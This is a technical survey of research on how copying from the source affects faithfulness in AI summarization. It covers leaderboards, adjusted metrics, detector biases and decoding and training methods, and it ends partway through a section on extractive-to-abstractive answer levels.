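The most and least abstractive of the 2025 models differ by only about six percentage points in their average share of new words. The gap between BART and PEGASUS was 22 points when Katwe and colleagues tested older fine-tuned models on CNN/DM articles. Each 2025 model's share also varied more from one paper to the next than the averages varied between models. A comparison of these models is therefore unlikely to detect a relation between abstractiveness and faithfulness unless it looks at individual summaries.

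Many of the new words near the start of the summaries were terms such as "study", "demonstrates" and "shows", which introduce a finding without adding to it. Length also complicates the comparison, because most of the models wrote far more than the prompt requested. A few extremely long outputs raised Qwen3's average to 153 words.

The paper says gpt-oss rephrases abstracts "without sacrificing factual detail", but it bases this claim on word overlap, and nobody checked the summaries for unsupported statements. The paper also tested no proprietary models.

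Jaaouine and King (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, treat similarity to the source as a proxy for the absence of hallucination. They gave six open-weight models, released between May 2024 and January 2025, eight abstracts on yeast biotechnology. Repeating one or two sentences of the abstract in the prompt made the summaries share more wording with the abstract, even when the researchers picked the sentences at random. The models may simply have copied the repeated sentences. Because the study defines hallucination by overlap with the source, it cannot test whether the two are related.

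### Studies that report both

Yuan and Zhang measured abstractiveness and faithfulness in GPT-4.1, o1, o3 and GPT-5, and found no consistent relation between them across prompting strategies and detectors. GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the newest model for which any of these studies reports both measures.

In *SAUCE* (2026), a study of conversation summaries, the models that stayed closest to the speakers' wording were not the most faithful. The study scores summaries by whether the conversation entails them. GPT-4o (2024) scored highest on faithfulness. Mistral 7B (2023) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) tended to keep specific wording and covered more of the conversation, but scored lower. The paper suggests that a smaller model may quote directly because it lacks the capacity to interpret what it reads.

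If that is right, comparing models could hide a trade-off that exists within each of them. A weak model would copy more and make more mistakes because it cannot paraphrase well, while a strong model would copy less and make fewer mistakes. Each model might still be more faithful if it copied more.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) reports human ratings of the informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness of summaries by more recent GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen and Kimi models. Comparing ratings like these with how much each summary copied from its source could test the relation.

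### Hallucination leaderboards

Public leaderboards cover many more models. Vectara, which sells hallucination-detection software, has run a widely used one since 2023. It asks each model to summarize the same articles and ranks the models by how often its own detector, HHEM, flags their summaries as hallucinated. Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* (2023) gave rates of 3.0% for GPT-4 and 5.6% for Llama 2 7B that November.

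In the FAQ for its leaderboard, Vectara acknowledges that a system that only copied from the source would get a perfect score. It accepts this because it treats summary quality as a separate matter. That is reasonable for a measure of faithfulness, but it means a model can improve its rank by rephrasing less.

In late 2025 Vectara moved to a harder set of more than 7,700 articles. Under the new prompt, the model must use only the information in the passage, infer nothing, and keep the summary under a fifth of the passage's length. A model that follows the prompt cannot return the whole article, but it can still copy a few sentences. Alongside the hallucination rate, Vectara publishes the average summary length and the share of articles each model agreed to summarize, but no measure of copying.

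Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate on the new articles, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, which had just come out, was at 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* (2026), a software vendor's copy of the May 2026 ranking, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 10.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 12.0%.

Several of the models with high hallucination rates are reasoning models, which used more new wording than other models in an earlier comparison on dialogues. Abstractiveness could therefore partly explain the high rates, but so could the detector or the length of the summaries, since one doubtful inference is enough for a summary to count as hallucinated. GPT-5's poor rank on the leaderboard is also hard to reconcile with Yuan and Zhang's study, where it had the highest human ratings for faithfulness.

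The detector, HHEM, is not very accurate. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), some of them Vectara staff, tested its open version on four sets of summaries with human labels. Its balanced accuracy on whole summaries averaged 65.8%, where guessing would give 50%. On FaithBench, which contains 750 summaries by models released up to 2024, it was only 52.6%. FaithBench was unusually hard for HHEM because its articles were selected for disagreement between HHEM and other detectors. The new leaderboard uses a commercial version of HHEM that these tests did not include.

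Tamber and colleagues built a second leaderboard around a more accurate method, FaithJudge. Before a language model judges a new summary, FaithJudge gives it other summaries of the same article, with the errors people marked in them. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy on FaithBench rose to 84.0%.

FaithJudge is less consistent about additions that are true. FaithBench's annotators labelled 84 summaries "benign", meaning they contained something missing from the article but supported by general knowledge. FaithJudge counted 34 of these as hallucinated and passed the other 50. A model that often adds correct background could therefore rank higher or lower depending on how the judge treats those additions.

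Measuring the coverage and density of the summaries behind these rankings would be an easy way to test the relation in newer models. Only Vectara can do this for its new leaderboard, because it keeps the articles private.

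## Telling a gain in faithfulness from more copying

Suppose researchers change how they train a summarizer, and annotators then judge 87% of its summaries faithful instead of 83%. The model may have become better at rewording its sources, or it may just copy more, which tends to make summaries more faithful whatever the method. Ladhak and colleagues point out that papers on improving faithfulness often did not report how much the summaries copied, so readers could not tell which had happened.

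### Effective faithfulness

Their solution is to compare each system with a control that copies the same amount. A system's effective faithfulness is its own faithfulness minus the control's. On Gigaword, the controls are the four BART models that they trained on headlines with different amounts of copying, without trying to improve faithfulness. For coverage levels between those of two neighbouring models, they estimate the control's faithfulness by linear interpolation.

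Take loss truncation, which skips the training examples that a model finds hardest to predict. Its headlines had a coverage of 79.55%, which is between the third control model (coverage 73.64%, faithfulness 86.67%) and the fourth (86.94% and 89.17%). The control's faithfulness at that coverage is therefore

86.67 + (79.55 − 73.64)/(86.94 − 73.64) × (89.17 − 86.67) = 87.78

Loss truncation scored 87.17%, so its effective faithfulness is −0.6 points.

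The fraction in the formula is 0.44, so someone could achieve the interpolated figure by using the fourth model's headline for a random 44% of articles and the third model's for the rest. These headlines would have an average coverage of 79.55% and an average faithfulness of 87.78%. A method has positive effective faithfulness only if it is more faithful than this kind of random mix of two ordinary models with the same average coverage.

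| System | Coverage | Faithfulness | Control at the same coverage | Effective faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BART, trained on all headlines | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
| Training only on words that DAE accepts | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.2 |
| Learned selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 |

Loss truncation and the method based on the detector DAE both look clearly better than ordinary BART, but neither matches the control, except on WikiHow, where the DAE method beat it. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement from such methods comes from extra copying.

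The Gigaword figures support only part of that conclusion. Loss truncation raised coverage by 3.4 points, which corresponds to a faithfulness gain of only 0.6 points on the control curve, but faithfulness rose by 3.8 points. Ordinary BART was below the curve at its own level of copying, and most of the gain came from closing that gap.

That gap may come partly from the curve flattening as copying increases. A model that copies heavily for some articles and lightly for others will have average scores below the curve. For instance, using the four control models equally often would give 67.9% coverage and 81.8% faithfulness, while the curve at that coverage is at 83.5%. Chance could also explain some of the gap. Each figure is based on 200 headlines, so none of the differences of two or three points in the table is reliable.

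The control has weaknesses. The models trained on the least extractive headlines may have learned to add facts as well as to reword, so a method that only stopped a model from adding facts could beat them without paraphrasing any better. Coverage counts single words, so a system and its control can have equal coverage even if one copies whole clauses and the other copies scattered words. The approach also needs references that vary in how much they copy, so that they can be sorted into groups.

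### Choosing among several summaries

The selector in the table chooses among four headlines for each article, one from each control model. It scores each one for faithfulness with a detector, then takes the most abstractive headline whose score passes a threshold. Ladhak and colleagues built the detector by fine-tuning FactCC on the human judgements they had collected for the control models. Without this fine-tuning, FactCC did not work well on these datasets. They used cross-validation so that the detector never scored a headline it had trained on.

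In a WikiHow example about staying hydrated during an illness, ordinary BART wrote "Drink plenty of water to stay hydrated", and the selector chose a version with "fluids" instead of "water". The article recommends both water and sports drinks, so "fluids" is accurate.

Raising or lowering the threshold changes how much the selector copies. Across six settings on Gigaword, coverage ranged from 54.8% to 79.9%, and the selector scored 0.1 to 2.7 points above the control in every setting. But all six settings reuse the same human judgements, so they are not six separate confirmations.

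To see how much a perfect selector could gain, the researchers ran oracle experiments, using human judgements to choose each summary. One oracle kept ordinary BART's headline if at least two of three annotators had accepted it, and otherwise used the headline from a control model that copies more. This reached a faithfulness of 89.6% at a coverage of 77.7%, about 2 points above the control. Another oracle, described earlier, selected from all four control headlines and reached 98.0% at a coverage of 63.6%, compared with 81.1% for the control at that coverage.

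Disagreement among annotators could by itself produce an effective faithfulness as large as 17 points. As an extreme case, suppose all four headlines for every article were equally good, and each annotator independently accepted each headline 80% of the time, close to the control models' real average of 82%. The best-rated of the four would then average 98%. Real votes are not independent, because some headlines are plainly wrong and most annotators notice. Still, the 98.0% is not a reliable measure of how often a faithful and abstractive candidate existed. Measuring that would require a new set of annotators to judge the chosen headlines.

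The selector is better evidence because it had no access to the judgements of the headlines it chose from. Its gain of 2.5 points suggests that a system can reword more without losing faithfulness if it can identify its failed attempts.

### Combining faithfulness and abstractiveness in one score

Dreyer and colleagues take a different approach and give a system credit for rewording. Their adjusted score is

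(2F + A)/3

where F is faithfulness and A is abstractiveness, measured with MINT. They give faithfulness twice the weight because they consider it a basic requirement and abstractiveness a desirable property of style. They acknowledge that no weight is correct in principle, and chose 2 because other combined measures commonly give the more important part double weight. A system that loses one point of faithfulness can make up for it with two points of MINT.

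They applied the score to five systems, using human judgements of 600 summaries from each system and dataset.

| Dataset | System | MINT | Faithfulness | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM | BART | 16.8% | 91.2% | 66.4 |
| CNN/DM | BERTSUM | 14.1% | 90.0% | 64.7 |
| CNN/DM | See and colleagues' network | 5.5% | 92.5% | 63.5 |
| CNN/DM | FastRL | 18.9% | 81.5% | 60.6 |
| CNN/DM | Bottom-Up | 17.2% | 67.3% | 50.6 |
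| XSum | BART | 80.2% | 45.3% | 56.9 |
| XSum | BERTSUM | 82.8% | 36.8% | 52.1 |

The clearest comparison in this table is between BART and Bottom-Up. They copy about equally on CNN/DM, so extra copying cannot explain BART's 24-point lead in faithfulness. BART rewords more faithfully, or at least copies more sensibly.

See and colleagues' network has the highest faithfulness but copies nearly everything, and the adjustment drops it from first place to third. It would be fourth if faithfulness and abstractiveness counted equally, and second if faithfulness counted four times as much. BART, by contrast, ranks first for any weight on faithfulness between about 0.2 and 8.7.

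A harder test is to apply the score to a single model while varying how much it copies. In the decoding experiment, the CNN/DM model's faithfulness fell from 94.8% with a reward for copying to 76.7% with the harshest penalty on it, while its adjusted score rose from 66.5 to 74.7. Someone choosing a setting by this score would pick the one at which nearly a quarter of the judged sentences were unfaithful. A system that copies everything and makes no errors scores 66.7, the same as one with a MINT score of 80% and errors in four out of ten summaries.

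So the score does not remove the effect of copying. If it did, it would stay roughly level as one model moved between copying and rewording. No single weight on faithfulness would achieve this for every model, because giving the same score at both ends of the range takes a weight of about 3.4 for the CNN/DM model, 2.5 for the XSum model and 1.7 for the two Multi-News models. Effective faithfulness avoids this problem by estimating from data how much faithfulness comes with a given amount of copying. Dreyer and colleagues' other comparison also avoids it by estimating each model's faithfulness at a MINT score of 50%.

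### Should rewording earn credit?

A combined score also assumes that rewording is good in itself. Ladhak and colleagues want summaries that are both abstractive and faithful, and note that anyone who wanted only faithfulness could train a model to copy. Such a model might serve many readers well.

Readers may prefer a reworded summary because it is shorter, clearer or more coherent. Dreyer and colleagues asked people to compare ordinary summaries with those written under the mild penalty for copying. People preferred the more reworded summaries only on CNN/DM, where the ordinary summaries copied most. On XSum, about 65% of comparisons were ties and the rest slightly favored the ordinary summaries. On Multi-News, people found the penalized summaries somewhat more coherent (39.8% against 35.8%) but less informative (34.7% against 39.8%). More rewording seems to help when a model copies too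 much and to add little when it already rewords a lot.

Giving credit for new wording also gives some credit for invented content. When a model adds a false name, the adjusted score falls because the summary is unfaithful, but the credit for new wording offsets a little of that drop.

It seems better to measure what readers want directly, by asking them about clarity, coherence and coverage of the main points, and to hold abstractiveness constant. How strictly to do so depends on the purpose. A newspaper choosing a summarizer needs to know which one makes fewer mistakes, and a system that achieves this by copying has a real advantage, but a researcher who claims that a model has become better at paraphrasing has to rule out extra copying.

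### Do detectors penalize new wording?

All these comparisons depend on accurate judgements of faithfulness. Human judgements are expensive, so most papers use automatic detectors. Ladhak and colleagues found that the average scores from three detectors (FactCC, DAE and an entailment model) rose with coverage across their Gigaword models. Human judgements rose too, so the increase alone does not show a fault in the detectors. A detector is biased if it rejects correct summaries more often when they use new words, or misses more errors when the surrounding text is copied.

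In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested five detectors of unsupported claims on human-labelled claims from 11 datasets of summaries, answers and other generated text. The detectors were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and three versions of MiniCheck, a model trained to check claims against a document. Godbole and Jia grouped the claims by the share of their two-word sequences that also occur in the source. All five detectors wrongly rejected supported claims more often when little of the wording matched the source. When most of it matched, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims in summaries.

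An invented example shows how much a detector that favors copied text can distort a comparison. Suppose two systems are each faithful in 90% of their summaries, but one copies and the other rewords. The detector accepts 95% of the copying system's faithful summaries and 50% of its unfaithful ones. For the rewording system, it accepts 80% of the faithful summaries and 20% of the unfaithful ones. The copying system then scores 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 50 = 90.5% and the rewording system 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 74%, a 16.5-point difference that comes entirely from the detector.

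The size of the bias is less clear, because claims that share few words with the source may be harder to check for other reasons, such as requiring an inference or combining facts from distant parts of a document. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers have to reword claims without changing their meaning.

*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite human-written summaries of stories, court judgments and computer science papers in several ways that should not affect their faithfulness, then compared the scores from six detectors. The rewrites affected scores most for the 351 summaries of European Court of Human Rights judgments.

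| Detector | Original | Paraphrased | Some words replaced by synonyms | Unrelated source sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

AlignScore fell by more than a quarter when GPT-4o paraphrased the summaries, and rose when GPT-4o inserted a copied sentence. MiniCheck and UniEval did not penalize paraphrasing. AlignScore fell by only 0.01 to 0.02 on the stories and the computer science papers, so the bias against paraphrasing depends on the kind of text as well as the detector.

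Nobody checked the rewrites by hand, and some may have lost legal precision. An entailment model flagged only 0.4% of the paraphrased legal sentences as contradicting the original summary, but it could have missed subtler changes. The researchers also tried rewrites that use negation, which sharply lowered most detectors' scores. Those results are weak evidence because some of the rewrites are wrong. For example, one changes a statement that a problem "remains unsolved" to say that it "remains solved".

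The comparison of prompting strategies for GPT-4.1 used AlignScore as its main detector, so these results make its findings harder to interpret. If AlignScore also scores paraphrases lower in that kind of text, some strategies that seemed less faithful may only have reworded the source more.

### Raising a score without fixing anything

Copying an article's first sentence is one way to get a high entailment score. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) found that copied text can raise the score of even a summary that contains an error. They used incorrect summaries that people had minimally corrected, and measured how much the correction raised each detector's score. They then added random sentences from the source to the uncorrected summaries. For most of the six detectors, this raised the score about as much as the correction did, or more.

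Averaging partly explains this. If a detector scores each sentence separately, adding a correct sentence to one wrong sentence raises the share of correct ones from zero to a half. But averaging does not explain why adding meaningless phrases such as "the document discusses" also raised scores from several detectors by 0.1 to 0.15. In one example, which the researchers picked because it was striking, MiniCheck's score for a claim about the "structural memory" of water rose from 0.005 to 0.49.

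The most robust detector in these tests was GPT-4o mini, a language model prompted to rate each summary. Its ratings changed when errors were really corrected and mostly stayed the same after the other changes. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) likewise finds that language models often agree with human judgments better than other evaluators do.

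However, a language model can rely on what it already knows instead of the source when judging a summary. Ramprasad and Wallace gave GPT-4o mini documents that they expected to contradict its knowledge. It rated a true but unsupported summary above a supported one in 3.1% of cases, and made similar errors in 0.2% of cases when the documents were accurate. A language model can also wrongly reject reworded claims, as GPT-4 Turbo and other detectors did in tests by Godbole and Jia.

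Detectors that generate questions from a summary and look for the answers in the source can mark down a correct answer because its wording doesn't match exactly. When Durmus and colleagues checked 100 questions from their own detector, FEQA, by hand, they found this error in 16% of cases, as with "Donald Trump" and "the President of the United States Donald Trump". FEQA's correlation with human judgements was 0.32 on CNN/DM and 0.26 on XSum in their study, but only 0.05 and 0.01 when Dreyer and colleagues tested it on other summaries.

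Scoring faithfulness with a detector instead of human judges can also change which system ranks first. FactCC gave FastRL's CNN/DM summaries 86.8% and BART's 75.9%, while human judges scored BART almost ten points higher than FastRL. Adjusting a score for copying does not correct a mistaken measurement of faithfulness. After adjustment for abstractiveness, FactCC ranked FastRL first of the five systems, although human judgement placed it fourth. Dreyer and colleagues suspect that FastRL makes errors that FactCC detects poorly.

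### Do people agree about reworded summaries?

People also find abstractive summaries harder to judge. Durmus and colleagues measured agreement as the average share of annotators who chose the majority answer. For BERTSUM, it was 95% on CNN/DM and 70% on XSum. The XSum figure is barely above the roughly 69% that five people tossing coins would average.

BERTSUM's results exaggerate how much new wording lowers annotator agreement, though, because almost all its CNN/DM sentences were faithful, and annotators agree easily when there is little to object to. Agreement on the other three CNN/DM systems was only 76% to 77%, even for See and colleagues' network, which copied far more than BERTSUM. Agreement on that network's output fell by less than six points on XSum, to 72%. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from more doubtful sentences rather than more new words.

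Agreement between annotators also varies with the source text. Lee and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.78 for how-to articles and everyday conversations but 0.42 for medical papers, even though annotators could see an AI model's verdict on each sentence.

Annotator disagreement can bias a comparison as well as add random noise. If annotators wrongly reject 10% of correct paraphrases but only 2% of correct copies, a flawless abstractive system will score 90% and a flawless extractive one 98%. The earlier experiments that found rewording reduced faithfulness relied on human judgements, so such errors could have exaggerated the effect. They could not easily explain the differences of 20 points or more between systems that copied about equally.

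### Comparing two systems

A fair comparison of two summarizers would involve these steps:

1. Run both systems on the same articles with the same target length, and report how much each one copies, using density or MINT as well as coverage.
2. Vary the copying of an ordinary model to produce a control curve, and compare each system with the curve at its own level of copying. If the two systems already copy about equally, as BART and Bottom-Up do, a direct comparison is enough.
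3. Have several people judge each summary against the source without knowing which system wrote it. Include some correct paraphrases and some errors hidden in copied text, to see whether the annotators treat them differently.
4. Judge enough summaries. If each gets a single verdict and about 85% are faithful, it takes roughly 1,600 per system to bring the margin of error on the difference down to 2.5 points. Using the same articles for both systems can reduce this number.
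5. Before using a detector, compare it with human judgements of both systems, separately for summaries with much and little copied wording. Godbole and Jia also recommend adjusting the detector's threshold until its estimated error rate matches the human one. On a set of CNN/DM summaries, doing this with one system's labels reduced the average misestimate for other systems from 3.9 points to 1.9. Choosing the threshold with the best balanced accuracy, a more usual method, increased it to 14.8.
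6. Count the supported facts in each summary as well as the errors, so that a system cannot win by saying less.

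## Ways to control copying, and what they cost

Filtering or rewriting reference summaries can make a fine-tuned summarizer more faithful, but it doesn't help someone who uses a large language model without fine-tuning it. Other methods change how a trained model selects words, or train it further to produce text that stays close to the source. Many of them make the model copy more, so its summaries have fewer errors but less rewording.

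### Promoting word pairs from the source

Dreyer and colleagues rewarded or penalized copied fragments according to their length. *BLooP* uses a simpler rule that looks back only one word. Before the model starts, the method lists every pair of neighboring words within the source's sentences. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which can be pieces of words.) At each step it finds the words that follow the last written word anywhere in the source, and adds a constant α to their scores:

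new score of v = old score of v + α, if the source contains the pair (last word, v)

Adding α multiplies a word's probability by e^α relative to unpromoted words. For the language model Llama 3.1 8B, α was 3, which gives a factor of about 20.

In the court example, suppose the model has written "the supreme court reserved its" and gives "verdict" a probability of 0.5. Because "its verdict" occurs in the source, the promotion raises that probability to about 0.95, assuming that no other likely word follows "its" in the source. "Decision" would rank first only if its original probability were more than 20 times that of "verdict".

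The method needs no training and very little computation, but its main drawback is that the model rewords less. When Llama summarized CNN/DM articles, the method reduced the share of the references' new words that appeared in its summaries from 4.0% to 2.0%, and the share of their new two-word runs from 3.5% to 1.5%. The proportion of the model's own new words that matched the reference barely changed (4.8% and 4.9%), so the model probably wrote about half as many new words.

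The evidence for greater faithfulness is weaker than the paper suggests. People compared Llama's summaries of 50 articles with and without the promotion, and judged the promoted summary more faithful in 9 cases, less faithful in 4, and equally faithful in 37. The paper calls this a significant improvement, but chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 27% of the time.

Looking back only one word also allows the model to join passages wrongly. One of the paper's examples of an improved summary contains such an error. The article, about the football club Sheffield Wednesday, quotes the chairman, Dejphon Chansiri, on a new management trio. With the promotion, the model Gemma 2 wrote "Aldridge said the trio would form", attributing the statement to the departing chief executive. Every pair of neighboring words in that phrase occurs in the article, because it quotes Aldridge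 on other matters. (Gemma's ordinary summary was wrong too, since it made Aldridge a member of the trio.)

### Looking ahead before choosing a word

Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, check where a word is likely to lead before the model commits to it. For each promising next word, the model quickly drafts the rest of the summary, and an automatic measure scores the complete draft against the source. The decoder then ranks the words by

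log P(summary so far) + w × h(completed draft, source)

where P is the model's probability, h is the faithfulness score and w is its weight. For h, they used BERTScore between the draft and the source. Identical words usually score higher than synonyms, so the method probably encourages some copying.

Annotators judged BART's summaries of 200 XSum articles. They found no errors in 43.5% of the summaries produced with beam search, a standard method that tracks several partial summaries at once. With lookahead, that share rose to 56.5%, a relative increase of 29.9%, while abstractiveness, measured with MINT, fell by a relative 7.3%.

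Wan and colleagues point out that the percentage gain in faithfulness is four times the percentage loss in abstractiveness, but the two percentages are calculated from different starting scores. BART's usual MINT (abstractiveness) score on XSum is about 80%, so a 7.3% drop would be about 6 points, compared with a 13-point gain in faithfulness.

Some of the 13-point lookahead gain could still come from copying. When Dreyer and colleagues rewarded copying enough to lower an XSum model's MINT score by about the same amount, faithfulness rose by 6.4 points. By that standard, extra copying would explain only about half of the lookahead gain, so lookahead's effective faithfulness would be positive. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different articles and annotators, and the 13-point gain has a margin of error of about 10 points.

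Lookahead took 3.00 seconds per summary, compared with 0.39 seconds for choosing the most probable word each time. According to *BLooP*, the number of generation steps grows with the square of the summary's length, which makes the method impractical for models with billions of parameters.

To avoid the delay, Wan and colleagues trained a new copy of BART on both the lookahead summaries and the original references. This copy took only 0.49 seconds and kept a little over half of the improvement, as measured by the detector DAE. An alternative that takes less computation is to generate ten summaries and use a combination of detectors to choose one. In the human evaluation, 49.5% of the summaries chosen this way were error-free.

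Lookahead lowered ROUGE-L on XSum from 37.1 to 35.3, but the summaries did not seem worse to readers. People who compared summaries from five decoding methods rated the lookahead ones most informative on both XSum and CNN/DM. Lookahead can also limit copying directly. Adding MINT to the faithfulness score, with a quarter of the weight, made the summaries more abstractive but slightly less faithful.

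### Training a model to prefer copied text

Long and colleagues started from a pattern they had found in RAGTruth, where models that copied more tended to hallucinate less. They found it in six models' answers to 839 questions, each with a source text.

This is only weak evidence that copying helps, because the six models compared differ in many other ways. The evidence also comes from question answering, where one copied sentence may be enough, while a summary usually has to combine several parts of a document.

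They then tested three ways of prompting a model to copy:

- CP-Order has the model extract the relevant sentences and put them in a sensible order.
- CP-Link also has the model write short transitions between the extracted sentences.
- CP-Refine has the model write an answer and revise it for up to five rounds, following a reviewer's comments on copying, faithfulness and relevance.

The table compares these with two ordinary prompts. The first number in each cell is faithfulness, averaged over the detectors MiniCheck and AlignScore. The second is perplexity, which measures how poorly the older language model GPT-2 predicts the text. Lower perplexity suggests more fluent text.

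| Prompt | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 72B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rely only on the source | 77.6 / 26.8 | 70.7 / 134.8 | 72.5 / 115.6 | 71.9 / 42.6 |
| Also cite the source | 60.5 / 18.8 | 77.4 / 25.2 | 81.6 / 25.4 | 74.6 / 31.3 |
| CP-Order | 87.7 / 47.3 | 91.4 / 29.2 | 91.7 / 34.7 | 91.0 / 40.3 |
| CP-Link | 89.3 / 52.8 | 82.0 / 20.5 | 86.8 / 33.5 | 80.5 / 32.8 |
| CP-Refine | 87.3 / 21.0 | 88.7 / 21.1 | 90.5 / 22.7 | 88.9 / 26.1 |

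Strict extraction made the text less fluent. With every model, CP-Order had a higher perplexity than both CP-Refine and the prompt that asks for citations. CP-Refine came within three points of CP-Order's faithfulness and was about as fluent as the answers from the citation prompt, but it can require several rounds of writing and reviewing. The two perplexity values above 100 come mainly from one dataset, perhaps because some answers there were very short.

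The faithfulness gains may be overstated, since AlignScore can favor copied text. When a language model judged how often the answers forced a link between unrelated facts, CP-Link did worst on all three datasets with both Llama and DeepSeek. Its transitions between copied sentences may create the same kind of false link that makes some extractive summaries misleading.

Long and colleagues next used these answers to train a model called CopyPasteLLM. For each of 365 questions, they generated three copying answers and three ordinary ones, removed poor answers and had a language model rank the rest. When they knew the correct answer, they added it to the end of the best copying answer and wrong answers to the end of the other copying ones. They then trained the model on the ranked answers using direct preference optimization, a form of preference training.

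The researchers tested CopyPasteLLM mainly on FaithEval, which supplies texts that contradict accepted science and counts an answer as correct if it follows the text. CopyPasteLLM's accuracy was between 89.3% and 92.8%, depending on the underlying model, and exceeded that of the best competing method by 12.2 to 24.5 points. However, 241 of the 365 training questions came from FaithEval. The researchers removed them from the test, but the model had still been trained on questions of the same kind.

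ConFiQA is a fairer benchmark because the training set included none of its questions. In its hardest part, every step of the reasoning conflicts with real-world facts. Llama 3.1 8B answered 15.5% of these questions correctly when told to rely on the text, and 83.5% after the training.

Copying explains only some of this improvement. Training on ordinary answers instead of answers that copy from the source gave worse results, but leaving out the added correct and wrong answers often reduced accuracy almost to that of the untrained model. More copying also isn't always better. CoCoLex, a decoding method that encourages copying, took about 99% of its words from the source, with a density of 50, and its responses contained the expected answer to 17.9% of FaithEval questions. CopyPasteLLM took 84% of its words from the source, with a density of 10, and its responses contained the expected answer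 to 37.2%.

Long and colleagues also examined how training had changed the model internally. They ran it with and without the source text. They treated likely words that appeared in the source as signs of reliance on it, and words from the answer written without the source as signs of stored knowledge. After training, the model gave more weight to the source's words and less to the others. Its internal representations of source words changed little, while those linked to stored knowledge shifted. The researchers infer that training reduced the model's confidence in its stored knowledge rather than improving how it processes the source.

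That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Any model that has learned to copy will give more weight to words from the source, and the finding about representations comes from comparing two-dimensional plots.

Relying on the source has drawbacks when the source is unclear or wrong. On biomedical questions that experts had easily agreed on, training raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 76.8% to 84.6%. On questions where the experts had at first disagreed, accuracy went from 46.4% to 44.9%, perhaps because no passage stated the answer clearly enough to copy. A model that scores well on FaithEval has learned to repeat false claims from a document, so its answers can be faithful to the document but factually wrong.

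### Methods that do not aim at copying

In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) had four small language models summarize news articles and chat dialogues, and used GPT-4o to mark the parts of each summary that the source did not support. They then fine-tuned the models on the summaries without marks, while penalizing only the marked words in the others.

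They compared three ways of doing this. Unlikelihood training adds −log(1 − p) to the loss for each marked word, where p is the word's probability. This is 2.3 when p is 0.9 but only 0.1 when p is 0.1, so it puts little further pressure on words that are already improbable. Gradient ascent adds log p instead, which falls without limit as p approaches zero. That may be why it worked only with a very small weight and otherwise damaged the model's ability to write coherent text. Task vector negation trains a separate copy of the model on the bad summaries and subtracts some of the resulting change in its parameters.

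For Llama 3.1 8B on the dialogues, AlignScore was 0.900 after training on the good summaries alone, 0.918 with either unlikelihood training or gradient ascent, and 0.928 with task vector negation. A score from GPT-4o also rose, but GPT-4o had annotated the training data too, so any bias in its judgments would affect both the training and the score.

Some of the summaries still contained errors. In one dialogue, Pam has to shop, cook and clean for a birthday, so she asks Robert to collect some balloons. In the summary from task vector negation, she asks for help with the shopping, cooking and cleaning.

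Wang, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*, leave the model unchanged. The model generates several summaries of the same source, which the method splits into sentences. A selection program scores each sentence for relevance and faithfulness, then chooses a fixed number while avoiding repetition. The method then puts the chosen sentences in the order of the source passages they most resemble.

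On Multi-News, this raised Llama 3 8B's MiniCheck score from 60.5 to 83.2 and its AlignScore from 59.0 to 72.6. ROUGE scores fell. People rated the selected summaries higher for consistency with the source, relevance, clarity and conciseness, but slightly lower for coherence. Coherence may have suffered because neighboring sentences can come from different drafts. Generating several drafts also takes more computation than generating one.

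Neither method requires copying, but both could increase it. Unsupported words are often new words, so a model that learns to avoid them may use less new wording in general. A selection program that relies on a detector may choose copied sentences more often if the detector is biased toward them. The main results in both papers don't include a measure of abstractiveness, so readers cannot tell how much of the improvement came from copying.

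### Useful answers and answers that are easy to check

Copying can also help readers check a text against its source. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, measured this in answers to 480 queries. The queries included real Google searches, requests for explanations suitable for a third-grader, questions that required several steps of reasoning, and requests for medical advice.

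They defined five levels of abstraction. The extractive level lists passages from the sources. For the quoted level, GPT-4 wrote an answer out of exact quotations, then rewrote it for each remaining level. The answers to a question therefore started from the same material, although they instructed GPT-4 to add information at the most abstractive level.

The table gives the average answer length and the share of sentences that their citations fully or only partly supported. The percentages come from the paper's counts of citation failures.

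| Level | What the answer may do | Words | Fully supported | Partly supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive | List source passages | 236 | not reported | not reported |
| Quoted | Join exact quotations | 57 | 90.3% | 2.5% |
| Paraphrased | Restate the same information | 60 | 88.7% | 6.6% |
| Entailed | Leave out details and draw conclusions | 33 | 85.2% | 9.9% |
| Abstractive | Add claims without citations | 38 | 76.2% | 12.4% |

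(The remaining sentences had no citation or only irrelevant ones.)

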